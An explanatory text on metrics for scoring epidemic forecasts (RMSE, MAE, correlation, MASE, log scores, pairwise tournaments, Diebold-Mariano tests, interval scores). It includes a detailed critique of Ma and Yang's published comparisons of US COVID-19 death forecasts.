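### Averaging state scores or pooling state-weeks

An evaluator with $J$ states can compute an RMSE for each state and average them, or compute one RMSE over all state-weeks. If $R_j$ is the RMSE in state $j$ and every state has the same number of weeks, the two results are

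$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j \qquad\qquad \text{Pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j^2}$$

Each state contributes to the average RMSE in proportion to its own RMSE, and to the pooled RMSE in proportion to the square of its own RMSE. The pooled RMSE is never smaller than the average, for the same reason that RMSE is never smaller than MAE. The two can also rank models differently, as in this invented country with one large state and nine small ones.

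| | RMSE in the large state | RMSE in each small state | Average of state RMSEs | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100 | 10 | **19.0** | 33.0 |
| Model Y | 80 | 15 | 21.5 | **29.0** |

Model X is better in nine states out of ten and wins on the average. Model Y wins on the pooled RMSE because the large state supplies 92% of X's squared error. With MAE the two calculations give the same number, provided that every state has equally many weeks. A table headed "RMSE, all states" should therefore say which version it contains. (Ma and Yang's state results, which the next section covers, are averages across states.)

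### How pooling can reverse a correlation

Pooling distorts correlation more. Suppose one place reports 900, 1,000 and 1,100 cases in three weeks and a model forecasts 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Another place reports 9, 10 and 11, and the forecasts are 11, 10 and 9. The forecasts fall while cases rise in both places, so the correlation is -1 in each, but it is 0.97 when all six pairs are pooled.

The sum of cross-products in the correlation's numerator splits into a part from within the places and a part from between them. The within-place part is -20,000 for the large place and -2 for the small one. The between-place part is 1,470,150, because both the forecasts and the observations average 1,000 in the large place and 10 in the small one. Dividing the total, 1,450,148, by the sum of squares for either series, 1,490,152, gives a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is high because the forecasts,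 like the observations, are much higher in the large place.

A forecast of 1,000 cases every week in the first place and 10 in the second would score even higher, with a pooled correlation of 0.99. Its correlation within each place is undefined because it predicts no change.

Dividing by population helps if it removes the difference in level between places. If the first place has 100 times as many people, both places have the same rates and the pooled correlation falls to -1. But real places differ in their rates too, so it is safer to compute a correlation for each place and report the spread as well as the average. Small places count as much as large ones in that average, even though chance affects their correlations more.

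The six pairs could also be three winter weeks and three summer weeks in one place. The correlation over the whole period would again be 0.97, inflated by the shared seasonal pattern described earlier.

### Splitting the period into phases

Scoring each phase of an epidemic separately avoids that problem. Cramer and colleagues divided 79 weeks of US COVID-19 deaths into four phases, and the best-scoring model varied by phase.

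Scoring only the weeks in which deaths turned out to double would favour a model that predicts a doubling every week, because its false alarms would all fall in weeks that aren't scored. Cramer and colleagues raise this objection to evaluations that look only at turning points. Scoring phases that include both a rise and a fall reduces the problem. An evaluator can also group forecasts by something known on the day they were made, such as whether deaths had risen over the previous two weeks.

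### Errors relative to persistence

To compare places of different sizes, an evaluator can divide a model's error by that of a persistence forecast for the same place and weeks. At horizon $h$, persistence predicts $y_{t-h}$, so

$$\text{Relative MAE} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|y_{t-h} - y_t|}$$

A relative MAE or RMSE of 0.8 means the forecast has 20% less error than persistence, whether the place has 10 deaths a week or 1,000.

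The ratio depends as much on the baseline as on the model. In the 20-week sine wave from the section on correlation, a flat line at the average has a relative RMSE of 0.85 four weeks ahead because persistence is so poor at that horizon. Reporting errors also weaken the baseline. Suppose a state reports 100 deaths every week except one, when it clears a backlog and reports 500. One week ahead, persistence misses by 400 in the backlog week and again the week after, when it repeats the 500. A model that always predicts 100 misses by 400 only once, so its relative MAE is 0.5. Cramer and colleagues found that large errors in their baseline tended to follow this kind of outlier, which most other models handled better.

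An ordinary average of the ratios over places can be misleading. If a model has half the error of persistence in one state and twice the error in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25. Dividing persistence's error by the model's also gives an average of 1.25, so each forecast appears 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean (here the square root of 0.5 × 2) is 1 whichever error is the denominator.

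Dividing each week's error separately is riskier. The percentage error, which divides by the observed count, is infinite if no one died that week and the forecast was above zero. Averaging percentage errors also favors low forecasts. For the lognormal belief in the section on RMSE and MAE, with a median of 100 deaths and a mean of 138, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is 53. Dividing by persistence's error for the same week fails whenever the count has not changed, because that error is then zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that such ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

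### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the model's MAE by the average one-week change in the data used to fit the model. If the fitting period has $n$ weeks, with counts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}|x_i - x_{i-1}|}$$

The denominator of MASE is the MAE of a one-week-ahead persistence forecast over the fitting period. It is zero only if the count never changed during that period, so MASE is nearly always defined. MASE was the only usable measure of those Hyndman and Koehler compared on three real series they chose as examples.

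Scaling errors by the average weekly change in the fitting period can mislead for epidemics, because that period may not resemble the test period. If counts changed by an average of 2 a week during a quiet summer, an average error of 50 in the following winter wave gives a MASE of 25, even if a persistence forecast would have had an average error of 80. Near-zero counts can also produce large scaled errors. A county with a single death in the middle of a 52-week fitting period has an average weekly change of 2/51, so missing one death later gives a scaled error of 25.5.

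A few places can therefore still dominate an average. *EpiCastBench* reports MASE for many national series. The results below compare a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network, with the naive forecast on seven series from the paper's long-term test.

| | Naive forecast | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.84 | **0.43** |
| Belgium | 2.36 | **0.06** |
| Brazil | 1.75 | **1.42** |
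| Canada | 3.47 | **1.05** |
| China | **1.71** | 18.00 |
| Colombia | **8.70** | 148.47 |
| Czech Republic | 2.46 | **0.12** |
| Average | **3.47** | 24.22 |

The network beats the naive forecast in five of the seven countries, but its average MASE is seven times as high, almost entirely because of Colombia. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.49, so by that measure the network roughly halves the error. Both summaries are valid, but an agency that cannot tolerate an occasional very large error should give more weight to the average MASE. *EpiCastBench* also reports each model's average rank, which limits Colombia's influence but ignores how large the network's error was there.

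### Scoring on a log scale

A third remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and observations before computing the error. The absolute error becomes $|\log\hat{y}_t - \log y_t|$, which depends only on the ratio of forecast to observation. For small errors, it is close to the percentage error.

It also measures the error in the growth rate. Suppose the last known count is $y_0$ and the epidemic grows at an average rate $r$ per week, so that after $h$ weeks it has reached $y_0e^{rh}$. If the forecast implies a rate $\hat{r}$ instead, Bosse and colleagues show that

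$$\left|\log(y_0e^{\hat{r}h}) - \log(y_0e^{rh})\right| = h\,|\hat{r} - r|$$

Ordinary MAE favours forecasters who underestimate growth, because overestimating the growth rate by the same amount produces a larger error in case counts. Suppose 100 cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 223 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149 cases, which is 73 too low, while one who assumes 0.3 predicts 332, which is 109 too high. On the log scale, both forecasts have an absolute error of 0.4.

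The log scale also changes the ranking of forecasts A, B and C from the first section, where the observed wave was 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 cases.

| | RMSE | RMSE of logs | MAE | MAE of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A (40% too low) | 91.2 | 0.51 | 80 | 0.51 |
| Forecast B (misses the peak) | 67.1 | **0.21** | **30** | **0.09** |
| Forecast C (off by 50 every week) | **50** | 0.32 | 50 | 0.30 |

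C loses its lead on RMSE because an error of 50 is large relative to 100 cases. B now leads on both measures despite falling 150 cases short at the peak.

Bosse and colleagues found the same shift in real forecasts for 92 weeks of the European COVID-19 epidemic. Scores on the original scale penalized models most for predicting further growth after a peak. Scores on the log scale penalized that mistake less and penalized missing the start of a new wave more. Switching scales hardly changed how the models ranked on any single forecast, but it did change how they ranked on average scores. The combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

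Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a constant $a$, often 1, to every forecast and observation. With $a = 1$, forecasting no deaths when 3 occur gives a log error of 1.39, while forecasting 1,000 when 3,000 occur gives only 1.10. With $a = 0.001$, the first error rises to 8.0. A very large $a$ instead restores the weighting of the original scale. Bosse and colleagues advise that $a$ makes little difference to counts more than five times its size. They also tried square roots, which reduce the weight of large counts less than logarithms do.

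Unlike with percentage errors, the best forecast under absolute log error is still the median, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the outcomes. Forecasters who already submit medians therefore don't need to change them. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log scores alongside ordinary ones, which seems right because Bracher and colleagues' objection about large death tolls still applies.

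### Models with missing forecasts

None of these measures is fair if the models forecast different weeks. Suppose persistence has an MAE of 20 in the quiet half of a year and 100 in the other half. Model F has MAEs of 16 and 80, which average to 48 over the year. Model G forecasts only the quiet half and has an MAE of 18. G's overall MAE is far lower than F's, even though F had the lower MAE in the weeks they both forecast.

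Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe the usual solution, a "pairwise tournament". For each pair of models $k$ and $l$, the evaluator computes both MAEs on the forecasts they have in common and takes the ratio $\theta_{kl}$. With $M$ models, including the baseline, the relative skill of model $k$ is the geometric mean of its ratios:

$$\theta_k = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{M}\theta_{kl}\right)^{1/M}$$

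The product includes the model's ratio with itself, which is 1. Dividing $\theta_k$ by the baseline's relative skill gives a scaled score in which the baseline scores 1.

In the example, F's ratios are 48/60 = 0.80 against persistence and 16/18 = 0.89 against G. G's are 18/20 = 0.90 against persistence and 18/16 = 1.13 against F. The relative skills are 0.89 for F, 1.00 for G and 1.12 for persistence, so the scaled scores are 0.80 for F and 0.90 for G, which now puts F ahead. If no forecasts are missing, the scaled score is the model's MAE divided by the baseline's.

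Researchers still use the method. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) applies it to estimates of how common each variant is, though some comparisons involve different sets of estimates.

The adjustment corrects for weeks that are hard for every model, but not for weeks that would have been especially hard for the model that skipped them. If G forecasts badly in every wave, its 0.90 still overstates its accuracy. Large states still have more influence, because each ratio compares average errors in deaths. Two models also need enough forecasts in common. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that have at least 50% of the forecasts. Cramer and colleagues required forecasts for at least 47 of 79 weeks, which guarantees that any two models share at least 15 weeks.

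### When a difference may be noise

Suppose two models have MAEs of 92 and 100 deaths over 80 weeks. Subtracting the first model's absolute error from the second's each week gives differences that average 8 deaths. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 30. If the weeks were independent, the standard error of the average would be $30/\sqrt{80}$, or 3.4. The average would then be 2.4 standard errors from zero, enough for significance at the 5% level.

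But a model that forecasts a wave badly usually does so for several weeks. If each weekly difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after and so on, the variance of the average is about three times what it would be if the weeks were independent. The 80 weeks then give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.8, and the average difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

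The Diebold-Mariano test builds this dependence into the standard error. If $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between weekly differences $j$ weeks apart, the original version for forecasts $h$ weeks ahead is

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\gamma_j\right)}}$$

The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts are correlated only if the periods they cover overlap. For example, four-week-ahead forecasts made in successive weeks share three unknown weeks. For one-week-ahead forecasts, the sum is empty, so the test assumes the weeks are independent and gives 2.4 in the example. Epidemic models rarely produce ideal forecasts, so this version of the test can greatly overstate confidence in the result.

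Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare several alternatives. One includes more lags, with decreasing weights, and raises the significance threshold to allow for uncertainty in the variance. For 80 weeks, it uses about 12 lags and a threshold of 2.41 instead of 1.96. In their simulations with 75 observations, one and three steps ahead, a common version with the usual threshold gave false positives for equally good forecasts in 6% to 10% of cases. The stricter version did so in 4% to 5%, close to the intended 5%.

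A simpler alternative is to split the 80 weeks into five blocks of 16, average the differences within each block, and run a t-test on the five averages. If the averages are 2, 15, -3, 20 and 6, their mean is 8 and its standard error is 4.2. The ratio is 1.9, below the threshold of 2.78 for five blocks.

A block bootstrap also keeps neighbouring weeks together, as in the test of ARGO described earlier. The evaluator draws blocks of, say, eight consecutive weeks at random, with replacement, until there are 80 weeks again, then recomputes both models' scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the score differences gives a confidence interval. This works as easily for RMSE, correlation or a ratio as for MAE. Short blocks break up the dependence between weeks and make the interval too narrow, but blocks as long as a wave leave only a handful to draw from. If the period contains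 only two or three waves, no resampling method can make up for the missing data.

Fifty states over 80 weeks give 4,000 score differences, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests because a national wave affects many states at once. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold-Mariano test has no widely accepted extension to many places. A practical solution is to average the differences over all places each week and test the single series, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does for weather forecasts.

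Retraining a model from different random starting points, or seeds, doesn't add weeks of test data. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) tests an influenza model with ten seeds. Ten wins out of ten would have a probability of about 0.001 if each were a coin toss, yet the Diebold-Mariano test was inconclusive against two of the three rival models. All ten runs used the same test period, so the wins are evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed, but not that it would hold in another winter.

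A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. In one of Shin and Schor's simulations, the forecasts differed in accuracy, but with 75 observations the tests detected the difference only 8% to 13% of the time at the two shorter horizons. With 1,000 observations, most of the tests detected it more than 70% of the time.

The same caution applies to *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023), which found that no team forecasting US COVID-19 deaths outperformed a simple benchmark one week ahead, though some did three and four weeks ahead. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, the benchmark was a curve through the last five weekly observations, and the data covered June 2020 to March 2021. With 40 weeks of data, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage one week ahead.

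An agency may still have to choose a model before the evidence is conclusive. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) considers an untested difference useful for this choice if the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known and nobody ran other comparisons and left them out. The second condition matters when many models compete. If 20 models were all exactly as good as persistence, testing each at the 5% level would still, on average, find one that appeared to differ.

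## A published comparison in which the metrics disagree

Ma and Yang published RMSE, MAE and correlation for the same forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths, nationally and by state, at horizons of 1 to 4 weeks. The metrics disagree in several places, and the tables are detailed enough to explain most of the disagreements. The forecasts cover 4 July 2020 to 5 March 2022. They are useful for studying the metrics, but they are too old for an agency to rely on when choosing a model today.

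### How the model works

Ma and Yang adapted ARGO, the influenza model described in the section on correlation. Their version is a linear regression that predicts each day's deaths separately. On day $T$, the forecast for $\ell$ days later is

$$\hat{y}_{T+\ell} = \mu + \sum_{i=0}^{6}\alpha_i\,y_{T-i} + \sum_{j}\beta_j\,c_{T+\ell-j} + \sum_{k=1}^{23}\delta_k\,X_{k,\,T+\ell-O_k} + \gamma_{\text{weekday}}$$

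Here $y$ is daily deaths, $c$ is daily cases, and $X_k$ is the Google search volume for the $k$th search term. The first sum covers deaths on the last seven days, and the second covers cases 7, 14, 21 and 28 days before the target day. The third uses each search term at its own lag, $O_k$, and the last term adjusts for the day of the week. A forecast cannot use data from the future, so any lag shorter than $\ell$ becomes $\ell$. For a forecast 28 days ahead, all four case terms use the count from the day the forecast is made.

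Ma and Yang estimate the model's coefficients from the latest 56 days by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, which sets many to zero. They then average the coefficients over three days to prevent sudden jumps, and sum the 28 daily forecasts into four weekly totals.

They started with 256 search queries. After dropping the rarer ones and smoothing out odd spikes, they tried lags of 4 to 35 days for each query and kept the lag that best predicted daily deaths from April to June 2020. They used the 23 queries whose correlation with deaths was above 0.5. Scoring began in July, so this choice did not use the test data. But US deaths fell for most of those three months, so any query that people were gradually searching for less could have passed the 0.5 threshold. Some of the 23 concerned vaccination, months before a vaccine was available.

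Ma and Yang compared ARGO with two cut-down versions and a persistence forecast. The "AR-only" version uses no search data, and the search-only version uses no past deaths or cases.

### Similar errors, different correlations

These are the national scores four weeks ahead, in deaths per week for RMSE and MAE.

| | RMSE | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | **3,610** | **2,610** | **0.81** |
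| Search-only | 3,664 | 2,637 | 0.73 |
| AR-only | 4,612 | 3,599 | 0.79 |
| Persistence | 4,578 | 3,602 | 0.65 |

AR-only and persistence have nearly the same error. Persistence's RMSE is lower by 34 deaths a week and its MAE is higher by 2, but its correlation is far lower. AR-only also has a higher correlation than the search-only model, even though the search-only model's RMSE is 21% lower and its MAE is 27% lower.

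The identity linking RMSE to correlation explains most of this. A persistence forecast has nearly the same average and variance as the observations, so its mean squared error is about $2s_y^2(1-r)$. Solving for $s_y$, the standard deviation of weekly deaths, gives about 5,500 at each of the four horizons. With a correlation of 0.79, AR-only could have reached an RMSE of about $5{,}500\sqrt{1-0.79^2}$, or 3,400, after the best linear correction, but it scored 4,612. The search-only model's RMSE was already about as low as its correlation allows.

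So AR-only's forecasts matched the shape of the observed series better but its scale worse. If they had no bias, the identity allows their standard deviation to be about 7,500 or 1,200. The first is much more likely, because Ma and Yang write that time series models were "easily carried away by the changes" in the winter of 2020–21. If so, AR-only's swings were more than a third too large.

An agency using the forecasts as issued would have done better with the search-only model. A modeller might prefer AR-only as a starting point, but only if they could estimate from earlier data how much to shrink its swings. ARGO, which uses both kinds of input, scores better than either on all three metrics at this horizon.

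MAE and RMSE also rank the search-only model differently against persistence. Its MAE is 13% lower than persistence's two weeks ahead and 19% lower three weeks ahead, but its RMSE is 5% and 3% higher. From three weeks ahead to four, its MAE rises while its RMSE falls, which suggests that a few large errors inflated the three-week RMSE.

### Third by MAE, last by RMSE

Ma and Yang also compared ARGO with six sets of forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, including the Hub's own ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts. The table gives national scores averaged over the four horizons, with ranks in brackets.

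| | RMSE | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | **2,000** (1) | **1,420** (1) | **0.94** (1) |
| ARGO | 2,619 (2) | 1,832 (2) | 0.89 (3=) |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 2,740 (3) | 2,138 (6) | 0.91 (2) |
| UA-EpiCovDA | 2,931 (4) | 2,105 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 2,932 (5) | 2,180 (7) | 0.89 (3=) |
| epiforecasts | 2,994 (6) | 2,061 (4) | 0.86 (6) |
| Persistence | 3,330 (7) | 2,538 (8) | 0.81 (8) |
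| UMass-MechBayes | 4,064 (8) | 2,025 (3) | 0.83 (7) |

UMass-MechBayes, which models how people move from susceptible to infected and then to recovery or death, ranks third by MAE, seventh by correlation and last by RMSE. Its MAE is well below that of persistence, but its RMSE is 22% higher.

UMass-MechBayes's ratio of RMSE to MAE rises from 1.51 one week ahead to 2.35 four weeks ahead, while the Hub ensemble's stays between 1.36 and 1.46. A ratio of 2.35 suggests a few very large misses. If UMass-MechBayes had matched the Hub ensemble's four-week scores in 85 of the 88 weeks and missed by 35,000 deaths in each of the other three, its MAE would be about 3,000 and its RMSE about 6,900, close to the published 2,969 and 6,966. Misses that large would have to be overestimates, because the US never reported 35,000 COVID-19 deaths in a week.

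In an earlier version of the study, a November 2021 preprint by Ma and Yang, the comparison ends on 9 October 2021. There, UMass-MechBayes ranks first of eight by average RMSE (1,858) and MAE (1,270), and ties with the Hub ensemble on correlation at 0.95. The collapse therefore came in the 21 weeks that the published version added, which include the Omicron wave.

Subtracting the preprint's error totals from the published ones gives rough scores for those 21 weeks, if every week counts once and the earlier errors did not change.

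| Four weeks ahead, national | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes, to 9 October 2021 | 2,242 | 1,631 |
| UMass-MechBayes, the next 21 weeks | about 13,700 | about 7,200 |
| Hub ensemble, to 9 October 2021 | 2,432 | 1,780 |
| Hub ensemble, the next 21 weeks | about 2,900 | about 2,200 |

Within each period, RMSE and MAE agree that UMass-MechBayes was slightly better than the ensemble in the first and several times worse in the second. They disagree over the whole series because RMSE gives more weight to the second period, the last 21 weeks, which accounts for about 92% of the model's squared error but only 58% of its absolute error. A health agency would have learned much more from splitting the scores by period than from choosing between the metrics, because the split shows that a model with an excellent record for 15 months failed in a new wave.

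The scores don't show the cause. Models of this type can project rapid growth too far, and Omicron changed the relation between infections and deaths. A faulty submission could have had the same effect.

### Better correlation in the states, larger errors

Ma and Yang tested three methods for the 50 states and Washington DC. The first applies ARGO to each state separately. The second, ARGOX-2Step, predicts the weekly change in a state's deaths from the previous change and three rough forecasts, based on state, regional and national data. It models most states jointly so that each state's forecast can use information from the others. The third, ARGOX-NatConstraint, also makes the state forecasts add up to the national ARGO forecast, leaving out Hawaii and Vermont because they had so few deaths.

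A final "winner-takes-all" ensemble picks whichever of the three had the lowest mean squared error over a 15-week training period, for each state and week. These are the scores for forecasts three weeks ahead, averaged over the states.

| | RMSE | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 139 | 87 | 0.58 |
| ARGOX-2Step | 165 | 100 | 0.66 |
| ARGOX-NatConstraint | 157 | 101 | 0.42 |
| Winner-takes-all ensemble | **108** | **64** | **0.73** |
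| Persistence | 140 | 87 | 0.59 |

ARGOX-2Step has a clearly higher correlation than ARGO, but its RMSE is 18% higher and its MAE 15% higher. One week ahead, it does better than ARGO on all three metrics. From two weeks on, its correlation is still higher, but its RMSE and MAE are worse. At four weeks, its RMSE is 254, compared with 182 for ARGO.

The first of two plausible explanations is the same as for AR-only. ARGOX-2Step may time the rises and falls better but get their size wrong, more so at longer horizons. The results for ARGOX-NatConstraint give this some support. Four weeks ahead, tying the state forecasts to the national forecast reduced the RMSE from 254 to 214, as expected if the state forecasts had added up to implausible totals. It also reduced the correlation from 0.56 to 0.34, so the forecasts followed the rises and falls in individual states less closely.

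The other explanation is that the metrics were averaged across states. Every state counts equally in an average correlation, but the states with the most deaths dominate an average RMSE or MAE. ARGOX-2Step could have been better in most states and much worse in a few large ones. An agency in a small state would then be right to prefer it, despite its higher average error. Telling the two explanations apart requires a state-by-state comparison.

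The metrics also disagree about the Hub forecasts at the state level. The epiforecasts model has an average RMSE of 163, well above persistence's 128, but its MAE is slightly lower (77.3 against 78.0) and its correlation is the same, at 0.64. UMass-MechBayes is again third by MAE but sixth by RMSE, a less extreme failure than in the national table, where it came last.

### Where the metrics agree

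The Hub ensemble ranks first whichever of the three metrics is used. It has the lowest RMSE, the lowest MAE and the highest correlation at every horizon, both nationally and in the states. These 24 comparisons are far from independent because they use the same deaths and the same weeks.

Its lead is also large. Nationally, its average RMSE is 24% lower than ARGO's and its MAE is 22% lower. The rankings differ mostly for models in the middle of the table, where the scores are closer. For example, LANL-GrowthRate ranks second by correlation and sixth by MAE, but the average MAEs of the models ranked third to sixth are within 5% of each other.

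High correlations one week ahead are much less informative. Persistence reaches 0.93 nationally, and the seven other entries range from 0.92 to 0.97. UA-EpiCovDA has a correlation of 0.94, but its RMSE and MAE are both about 5% higher than those of persistence. Three of the six Hub entries have a higher MAE than persistence at this horizon.

The ensemble's correlation of 0.97 is a real improvement on 0.93, though the difference looks small. By the formula in the section on correlation, it corresponds to a potential reduction in RMSE of about a third. The actual reduction was 28%.

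### Retrospective forecasts against real submissions

The Hub teams submitted their forecasts before the deaths occurred, while Ma and Yang produced theirs afterwards as a retrospective test. Ma and Yang gave the model only data from before each forecast date, but a retrospective modeller can still see how a design performs and change it. A team that submitted a bad forecast in January 2022 could not change it after the deaths were known.

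In the preprint, the search-only model has a national four-week RMSE of 4,398 over 67 weeks, so its squared errors add up to about 1.30 billion. The published RMSE of 3,664 over 88 weeks gives a total of about 1.18 billion. Adding weeks cannot reduce a sum of squares, so the errors for the earlier weeks must have changed between the two versions.

ARGO has the same problem. Its four-week RMSE fell from 4,127 to 3,610 between the versions. If its earlier errors had stayed the same, its RMSE for the 21 new weeks would be about 520 and its MAE about 1,660, which is impossible because RMSE is never smaller than MAE. Ma and Yang most likely reran their models with different settings or data. That isn't improper, but the Hub teams couldn't do the same. ARGO's rank on national four-week RMSE also rose from fifth to third, possibly in part because of the rerun.

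ARGO was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on the unrevised New York Times counts, but Ma and Yang scored it against the corrected Johns Hopkins series. Any difference between the two series adds to the error of both ARGO and persistence, which repeats the New York Times figure and so can be wrong even when deaths do not change. Ma and Yang warn of jumps and spikes in the Johns Hopkins data for some states, and these affect RMSE most.

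The results also depend on which models were chosen for comparison. More than 100 teams had submitted forecasts, but Ma and Yang kept only the top six entries with no missing values for the places and weeks in the study. Requiring complete entries avoids unfairly comparing models on different weeks, but it also excludes any team that missed a single submission, however good its forecasts were.

### Squared error in the model's design

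ARGO uses squared error to choose the lag for each search term, estimate the coefficients, and choose among the three state methods. It is therefore fitted to predict the mean of each day's deaths, which suits both RMSE and the later step of adding daily forecasts into weekly totals. A Hub team that submitted medians would have had a slight disadvantage on RMSE and a slight advantage on MAE.

Selecting by squared error alone doesn't seem to have hurt the state ensemble much on the other metrics. It has a lower MAE and a higher correlation than each of its three components at every horizon. The improvement in RMSE is surprisingly large. Four weeks ahead, all three components have a higher RMSE than persistence (182, 254 and 214 against 170), yet switching among them lowers the RMSE to 135. The strategy works only if the method that did best recently keeps doing best, and the most convincing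 way to confirm that it does would be a test on forecasts submitted in real time.

Ma, Ning and Yang (2023), in *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, again selected models by mean squared error and reported the same three metrics, but they added two scores for prediction intervals. Results from the 2022 study had already suggested that such scores were needed. Its 95% intervals for the states contained the outcome only 88.2% of the time one week ahead, and RMSE, MAE and correlation do not measure interval coverage.

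### Smoothing before or after the forecast

Ma and Yang also tested whether it is better to smooth the daily data first. ARGO-Smooth replaces daily deaths, cases and searches with seven-day smoothed values. The standard version keeps the raw daily data, adjusts for the weekday and smooths only at the end, by adding the daily forecasts into weekly totals.

The standard version followed sudden changes in deaths better, and Ma and Yang conclude that smoothing the output is more robust than smoothing the input. This is to be expected, because an average of the last seven days describes the epidemic as it was about three days ago, so a model that starts from it responds late when the trend changes. The result applies to a model with weekday terms, and a model without them might still benefit from smoothed inputs.

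### Unclear counts and small mismatches

The number of weeks in the Hub comparison is uncertain. Ma and Yang give the period as 4 July 2020 to 5 March 2022, which contains 88 weeks ending on a Saturday, but add "29 prediction submission records". The preprint gives the same number for a period 21 weeks shorter, so the figure is probably left over from an earlier version. ARGO's national scores are also the same in the Hub comparison as in the comparison with its own variants, which Ma and Yang describe as weekly. This makes 88 weeks more likely for both tables. If the true number were 29, the gaps in the middle of the ranking would be even less reliable than they look.

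The paper has a few other inconsistencies. The one-week RMSE of persistence is 2,069.72 in one national table and 2,079.87 in the other, and only the first fits the printed average. The correlations for persistence also differ between the tables by 0.01 at two horizons. One of the three peaks in deaths is dated in the text to September 2022, two months after the paper came out; the year should presumably be 2021. None of these errors changes a ranking, but they are a reason not to draw conclusions from the difference in MAE between AR-only and persistence, which is only 2 deaths a week.

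### A similar conflict in 2026

Newer models still rank differently on different metrics. In *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics*, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) introduced STEN, a neural network that combines each region's history with that of its neighbours and generates many possible futures. They compared it with NHiTS, a neural network that forecasts each series at several time scales, on the last 13 weeks of a US influenza-like illness series that ends in January 2017. The table also includes two of their other baselines: the neural network DeepAR and GSTAR, a classical statistical model with links between regions. Scaled RMSE is the forecast's RMSE divided by the RMSE of a one-week persistence forecast over the fitting period.

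| | MAE | RMSE | Scaled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEN | **65.9** | 119.1 | **1.14** |
| NHiTS | 102.9 | **118.5** | 1.84 |
| DeepAR | 173.2 | 361.3 | 3.47 |
| GSTAR | 179.3 | 322.4 | 3.10 |

STEN's MAE is 36% lower than NHiTS's, but NHiTS has a slightly lower RMSE. Some disagreement in this direction would be expected, because STEN's point forecast is the median of 100 simulated futures, and a distribution's median minimizes expected absolute error.

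However, the scaled scores cast doubt on it. Dividing RMSE by scaled RMSE should give the same number for every model if they all share the same persistence baseline. It gives about 104 for STEN, DeepAR, GSTAR and most of the others, but 64 for NHiTS. The NHiTS ratio of RMSE to MAE, 1.15, is also suspicious, because it would mean that the model made errors of similar size in all 50 states, from Wyoming to California.

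Both oddities would make sense if the RMSE for NHiTS were an average of 50 state RMSEs, while the RMSE for STEN pooled all the states and weeks. Pooling raises RMSE when the states differ in size, but does not change MAE. If the scaled score for NHiTS is comparable with the others, its RMSE would be about 190 when calculated the same way as STEN's, and STEN would score better on both metrics.

DeepAR and GSTAR provide a smaller but more reliable example. DeepAR has a 3% lower MAE, and GSTAR has an 11% lower RMSE. Their scaled scores are consistent with the unscaled ones, so DeepAR probably made larger occasional errors, but the result comes from one 13-week period.

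*EpiCastBench* tested NHiTS more broadly, alongside 14 other models on 40 epidemic data sets. NHiTS had a high median MASE (mean absolute scaled error), but at the longest horizons (30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months) its RMSE approached that of the two leading models, TimesFM and Chronos-2. A difference in averaging is a less likely explanation here, because all the models ran in the same software with the same scoring rules. The contrast can't be attributed to squaring alone, because MASE differs from RMSE in its scaling as well as in how it penalises large errors.

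TimesFM and Chronos-2 are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of time series before they are applied to any epidemic data. They had the lowest median errors across metrics and horizons, and the naive forecast had the highest. As in the US death forecasts, the choice of metric mattered more for the models in between.

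## What the three metrics cannot show

RMSE, MAE and correlation do not measure how certain a forecaster is. One forecaster may be almost certain of 100 deaths while another thinks anything from 45 to 180 is plausible. If both submit 100, they get the same scores, even though a planner would treat the two forecasts very differently.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

The simplest check on stated uncertainty is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. For 95% intervals, it should be close to 95%. Coverage can't rank models by itself, because an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome. A fair score also has to penalize wide intervals.

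The interval score does both. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated probability $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - u)$$

The first term is the interval's width. The second penalizes overprediction, when the outcome is below the interval, and the third penalizes underprediction, when it is above. A 95% interval has $\alpha = 0.05$, so each death by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 times as much to the score as each death of width. For a 50% interval the factor is 4.

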